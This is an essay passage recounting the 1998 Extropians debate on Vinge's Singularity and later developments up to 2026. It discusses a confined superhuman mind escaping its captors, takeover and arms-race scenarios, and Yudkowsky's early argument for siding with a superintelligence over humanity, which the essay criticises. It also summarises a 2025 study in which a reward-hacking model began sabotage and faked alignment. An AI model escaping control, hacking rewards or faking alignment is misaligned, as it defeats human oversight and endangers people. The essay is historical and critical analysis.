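More answered the first with Vinge's own point that a very fast dog still cannot play chess. A human-level mind running at high speed would still have to wait for experiments, and would still have a human's limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. More noted that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not made anyone much smarter. A community of researchers can make up for slow brains by dividing the work. Without better ideas about what intelligence is, faster thinking would not help much, and large improvements could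 take years, decades or centuries.

The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because they cannot open up their own brains and try out changes, whereas an AI's developers can copy it, alter the copy and test the result. Copying also matters to More's expectation that a few fast minds would make little difference but millions would bring "impressively swift improvements". Software is easy to multiply, as Hanson had argued about uploads.

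More argued against the second assumption on economic grounds. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganise around the technology. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," More wrote. He thought the most likely route to superintelligence was a closer integration of people and machines, which would spread widely and speed up the whole economy.

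Benford made a similar point using physics, where a simple "resistive term", like friction in an equation of motion, removes any singularity. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, but thought that superhuman minds would soon build their own infrastructure and stop depending on everyone else. If he was right, human institutions could hold them back only for a while. Max More accepted part of this, since he made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could probably develop nanotechnology quickly. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long a superintelligence would have to rely on human factories and customers.

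### Vinge's odds

In reply to More, Vinge repeated that he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. He spent most of the answer on a future in which machines never reach human intelligence. He imagined how an analyst in 2050 might explain the failure by "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so a second thousandfold increase in power would help no more than the first. Vinge did not present this as a true law, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

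He said he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers kept specifying large systems step by step and those systems kept failing. If they turned to less predictable methods modelled on biology, he thought the Singularity was probably coming. Developers now train their strongest AI systems instead of writing out the rules, so by this test events have favoured the Singularity.

On 15 September Vinge ranked the possibilities from most to least likely, while calling it foolish to bet:

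1. A very hard takeoff, starting in networks of many small computing devices.
2. No Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines are together becoming a single superorganism.

Vinge expected Metaman to be a gentle transition, but thought intelligence amplification might develop slowly and then explosively. The top two entries on his list are a sudden transformation and no transformation at all, though he gave no percentages. He was evidently much less certain of the outcome than the abstract of his 1993 essay suggests.

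### A wall or a fog

Vinge had also said that humans could no more understand superhuman minds than goldfish can understand us. Hanson objected that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale, with each unable to understand those above it. Goldfish fail to understand us, he argued, because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language and a growing science of minds, and Hanson saw no reason why people could not learn whatever new concepts they needed. Groups also already manage systems too complex for any one member. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people looked, as it always had, rather than suddenly impossible to foresee past some point.

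Sullivan went further. He thought a patient human could eventually understand any superhuman idea, because a person with enough time and memory can work through any computation a machine can perform. The gap would be like the one between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. But this would not help people forecast a superintelligence's actions if they needed a thousand years to follow a plan that would take effect next week.

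Bostrom separated three claims that people tended to combine under the word "singularity": very rapid progress (which he called Verticality), the creation of superintelligence, and Unpredictability. He accepted that the first two could be true and the third false. Unpredictability is a strong claim because it means that knowledge of the world after the Singularity is impossible, not just scarce. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help.

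Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour, and the values their makers gave them would explain more. People might still be unable to imagine what life would feel like in such a world, but he saw this as a different kind of ignorance that does not prevent useful forecasts.

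Nielsen added that prediction only means giving some outcomes better odds than others, and that physics already rules some out. In 1982, for example, two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be. He was less confident about forecasting social, political and economic institutions, which is already hard today.

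Finney took the comparison with lower animals literally. Insects may understand nothing, but a butterfly's instincts amount to a working model of its world. It treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done very well alongside people without understanding human society. Perhaps people could likewise predict the few aspects of posthuman behaviour that mattered to them.

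The analogy is ingenious, but insects acquired those instincts over a vast number of generations in which the ones with bad models died. Humans would have no such history with superintelligence. A cockroach's model of people is also incomplete, since it doesn't include insecticide until the cockroach has been sprayed.

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person but would have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by a huge unconscious organisation beneath it. He defended only the milder claim that life and technology would be less knowable than in the past. Hanson had asked him to rebuke fans who treated unknowability as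 a reason not to think about the future. Vinge replied that speculation was fun and, if the takeoff was soft, "a matter of life and death".

Vinge still preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon". Mike Lorrey, a list member, had argued that people who became smarter would also see further, so the Singularity would recede forever. Vinge answered that "horizon" implies that the same person walks towards it. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child, which nobody would describe as the embryo merely moving on to better things.

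### Why the debate lost its focus

By 11 September Hanson was complaining that people preferred to discuss their own ideas of the Singularity. Yudkowsky saw no problem with that, since he thought Vinge's account was correct but too abstract to debate until someone turned it into a specific model. Five days later, after reading Vinge's ranking, Hanson gave up. He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Hanson added that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing and speed were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

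This was a little harsh, because Vinge had used his analogy to defend the claim that change would be fast, and had named signs people could use to check his forecast. But he never answered Hanson's question about how much progress would speed up if thinking became faster. Yudkowsky wrote a parody in the style of the King James Bible in which the mathematician, the economist and the nanotechnologist each see the Singularity in terms of their own field. Mitchell Porter, another commenter, said he had settled the open questions by tossing a coin.

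### The dispute over speed since 1998

In 2025, More returned to the subject in his newsletter *Extropic Thoughts*, publishing "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. Both titles fit the position he took in 1998.

Researchers can now test how well AI does AI research, which nobody could in 1998, and the results point both ways. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", which estimated the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models complete half the time. This length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. This is very fast, but a steady doubling is exponential growth, whereas in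 Yudkowsky's arithmetic the doubling time keeps shrinking. In October 2026, for "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", the research group Epoch AI had models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. That supports More's view that extra thinking achieves little without better ideas. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores cannot show whether AI is getting better at coming up with such ideas.

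## Could superhuman minds be controlled, and would they be hostile?

A slow transition would give people time to correct their mistakes, but only if they could control a superhuman mind. Eric Drexler, the best-known theorist of nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine such a mind, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge doubted this. In his 1993 essay, he asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with limited access to data, by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. The prisoner would have some 19,000 years to think for every week that passed for the captors. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out.

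A confined superhuman mind could not escape by thinking alone. It would also need some way to affect the outside world. But its captors keep it for its answers, and every answer they act on gives it some influence. They could make the confinement much safer by ignoring the answers, but then they would have no reason to keep it.

Another precaution is to build rules into the mind itself. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. He expected bans to fail for a similar reason. He argued that the economic, military and artistic advantages of automation are so great that, even if every government feared the Singularity, forbidding an advance would only ensure that somebody else got it first. These arguments are weaker where customers want the rules. An airline, for example,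 would not want a more capable autopilot that ignored the flight plan, though an army that feared falling behind its rivals might be less careful.

Vinge thought the results could be "pretty bad". Humanity might die out, but he did not consider that the scariest possibility. Superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, perhaps as controllers in machines or as components of larger minds, and these might be the closest thing left to human beings. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but so single-minded that people in the 1990s would have put them in a mental hospital.

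Vinge could not recommend intelligence amplification as a safe alternative, because enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He argued that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to see competition as deadly, and that a mind built from nothing might be kinder. This is a problem for More's hope that people would avoid a conflict with the machines by merging with them. Vinge's best hope was that humans would become their own successors and treat unaltered people well, perhaps even letting them seem to be the masters of godlike slaves. He thought people could still influence how the change began, and that small actions could have large effects, but they might not know which actions were right.

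### What the magazine printed

*Extropy*'s contents show little of this alarm. Reboil lists no article with a title about controlling a superintelligence. The closest is a forum on "nanarchy" in issue 12, with contributions from Hanson, Finney, Drexler, Nick Szabo and a writer named Dinkelacker. *Nanotechnology Glossary N* (2008) credits the word to Mark Miller and defines it as automatic law enforcement by nanomachines or robots, "without any human control". The forum's heading fits that definition, as it mentions automated police and defence systems.

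It was therefore about machines that people would deliberately put beyond their own control, presumably so that no official could abuse them. The idea depends on the machines keeping to their rules, which is more plausible for simple robots than for the minds Vinge had described. A machine-written abstract of what seems to be issue 11 describes nanarchy as a way for autonomous agents to prevent wars among civilisations expanding rapidly after a singularity. This is weak evidence that some contributors saw uncontrolled machines as a source of safety.

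Issue 13 contained Platt's "Two Questions for Extropians" and a response by More, but neither title connects the exchange with machines. In the same issue, Hanson warned that copying would change what uploads value, but that danger comes from selection among many minds, none of which has to be hostile.

### Does intelligence lead to good values?

The question came up in the 1998 comments on Vinge's essay, after Extropy's print run had ended. Yudkowsky warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. He said he did not know whether the Singularity would upgrade people or "disassemble us for spare atoms". He said he would balance the interests of both while he could, but would side with the Singularity if he had to choose.

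He reasoned that nobody yet knows what the ultimate good is, and that superintelligent beings would be better at working it out, more likely to be influenced by it and better able to bring it about. He concluded that the best goal for now is to create them. He thought they would also think of any rational objection a human could raise, and would change course or shut themselves down if their existence were evil. If they exterminated humanity, he argued, their reasons would be so compelling that a person raised to their level would agree to die.

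Yudkowsky recognised that this depends on moral questions having true answers. He wrote that if values are arbitrary products of evolution, he could be "suicidally wrong", although immortality might be worth the risk. He still put goals that reason might support ahead of goals that we merely happen to have.

Even if moral truths exist, a mind could work out what is good and not care, just as a person can know that a lie is wrong and tell it anyway. Yudkowsky's argument works only if knowing moral truths would motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind, and he gave no reason to think it would.

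He also thought it dangerous to impose fixed goals on an AI. An instruction to serve humans fails if the machine comes to count robots as "humans" or extermination as "serving". He credited this point to the novelists Isaac Asimov and Greg Egan. He proposed instead an AI that would hold each goal only because some chain of reasoning supported it. If the reasoning went wrong, the AI would lose the goal and become inert, whereas an AI with imposed goals would keep acting. But this protects against only some errors, because bad reasoning can also lead to a bad goal.

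Bostrom took the opposite view of values in his comment. He expected a superintelligence to have the values its makers gave it, and never to change the most basic ones. Some people assumed that any sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and pursue a worthier purpose, but Bostrom thought this was at most a law of human psychology, which need not apply to a superintelligence. He found nothing implausible about a superintelligence devoted entirely to turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he could not imagine why anyone would choose to build one.

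The main question is therefore whether intelligence leads to good values. If it does, people should build the most intelligent mind they can and leave it free; otherwise, the outcome depends on the values its makers give it. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would gradually rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever contained the most of its chosen value. The future would then follow one of several "tracks", each leading to a different final state, and the values of the most influential people at the time would probably determine which.

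Bostrom's argument was stronger, since getting better at reaching a goal does not by itself change the goal. A better chess program still aims only at checkmate. But he worried too little about error. He thought a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake, and Yudkowsky's example shows how ordinary that mistake might look. A machine could misread an instruction to serve humans and pursue the misreading forever, filling the universe with park benches that nobody wanted.

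Vinge replied that Yudkowsky's comment moved him strongly, and that this was a reason to be careful. Many successful ideologies have presented an event as both good and inevitable, and he noted that this combination persuades people whether or not it is true.

He also attached an optimistic sketch from 1996. People fear superhuman minds, he wrote, because they remember how humans treat animals. He preferred to compare these minds to bacteria, which exchange genes across many types, and to companies, whose knowledge can outlast their failure. In a network of billions of minds with weak boundaries between them, the losers of a competition could continue to take part. But the company comparison is less comforting about people than about knowledge, because a bankrupt company's methods may survive at a rival firm while its staff are out of work.

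### Peaceful neighbours or an arms race

Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over. He argued that very intelligent beings may have neither the desire nor the ability to run other people's lives, and pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth. Superintelligent machines might similarly occupy a niche that people hardly use, and people might even harness them, as they did the mould that produces penicillin.

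Vinge found this plausible and suggested that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. He added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck where people live.

However, the comparison with bacteria understates the danger to humans. Bacteria survive our attacks partly because, as Vinge explained in his sketch, they can share genes that defeat antibiotics. People would be more like large wild animals, which have lost much of their land to farms although few farmers wished them harm. And if Bostrom was right that a superintelligence would rearrange all the matter within reach, humans would have no safe niche.

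Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, doubted that the first owner of a superintelligence could use it to rule everyone else. This would be possible only if no other technology could stop it and rivals could not escape it, even by hiding or infiltration. The owner would also need to be able to detect all competing projects, be far enough ahead to prevent them, and be willing to risk irrational counterattacks by desperate groups. The United States had nuclear weapons first and still could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg expected superintelligence to emerge from earlier research and prototypes, with several groups competing. He also thought a small group could not get far ahead in every field, because it would need too many specialists.

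That last obstacle might disappear if the superintelligence could do the specialists' work itself, running as many copies as its owner could afford. Members of the Extropians list continued to disagree about the subject. In September 1999, Hanson wrote there that people usually feared a takeover by a small laboratory. He found this hard to take seriously, but acknowledged that others clearly took it seriously.

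In his 1998 comment, Chislenko proposed research on systems of many independent agents, designed with safeguards and ways of balancing one against another to prevent domination. He wanted to avoid a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", a reference to the collective mind in *Star Trek*. The proposal applies the magazine's preference for unplanned order to the problem of safety. It depends on the agents remaining roughly equal in power, which a very fast takeoff could prevent.

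In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge described the most frightening scenario in the discussion, and it does not require a hostile machine. He imagined two countries with military programmes to build a superintelligence, each convinced that whoever succeeded first would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race would speed up until, in the final hours, both sides took enormous risks. Vinge thought this "might be a real extinction event". Sandberg's doubts about domination would prevent the race only if both governments shared them, because believing that the winner takes everything is enough to start it.

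### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky still wanted to build superintelligence quickly in a post that the list's archive files under March 2000. He asked that computers made with nanotechnology go to Moravec, the AI researchers Douglas Hofstadter and Douglas Lenat, and himself. He hoped to keep the machines free of regulation, but would settle for four or five licences. He needed at least 10¹⁷ operations per second, ten times the figure Merkle had chosen for a brain. With 10²⁴, he could evolve a population of minds.

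His views then changed in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he treated benevolence as something designers must work to achieve. In a 2008 essay, "That Tiny Note of Discord", he recalled believing in 1997 that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and he now saw that he had confused what is right with an argument that would compel every possible mind. Others on the list also worried about design. In January 2001, Michael Butler wrote that people had to do a good job of "raising" superintelligences. He distrusted AI enthusiasts who wanted to discard the "lizard brain", because they might throw out something important from the mammal brain too.

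By 2025 Yudkowsky had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in January 2026 he debated More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More online. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer describes himself as firmly pro-AI, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could kill people without hating them if it wanted their atoms for something else. His example was a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible, which is similar to Bostrom's park bench example. Yudkowsky and Sandberg each said they might have invented the paperclip example. Yudkowsky had already mentioned spare atoms in 1998, when he was prepared to side with the machines.

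He also argued that modern AI systems are "black boxes" whose workings nobody can inspect, and that this makes it nearly impossible to ensure that a superintelligence built the same way would have the values its makers intended. Mindplex's writer replied that people are black boxes too. That is true, but one unpredictable person can rarely kill everyone else.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence on how AI systems acquire unintended goals. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and also began to attempt sabotage, cooperate with malicious people and fake agreement with its training.

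In the debate, More mainly replied that doing without advanced AI is deadly too, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI could help prevent it. This gives old and sick people a strong reason to want AI soon, but it is a weaker reason to risk extinction, which would also kill the young and prevent all later generations.

Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. On the list in August 1997, Sandberg had recommended a similar defense against nanotechnology, with several automated "active shields", each slightly different from everybody else's. If each of five layers misses one attack in ten, and the failures are independent, only one attack in 100,000 gets through all five. But a superintelligence could look for an attack that defeats every layer, and then the failures would no longer be independent.

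Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would call the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. Such enforcement would answer Vinge's objection that a ban merely lets somebody else build a superhuman mind first, provided the two countries would rather enforce the treaty than race each other.

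Vita-More told the other three debaters that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." The Mindplex article used this to argue for accepting some misalignment between humans and machines too. But none of the four debaters is powerful enough to overrule the others, as a superhuman machine might be.
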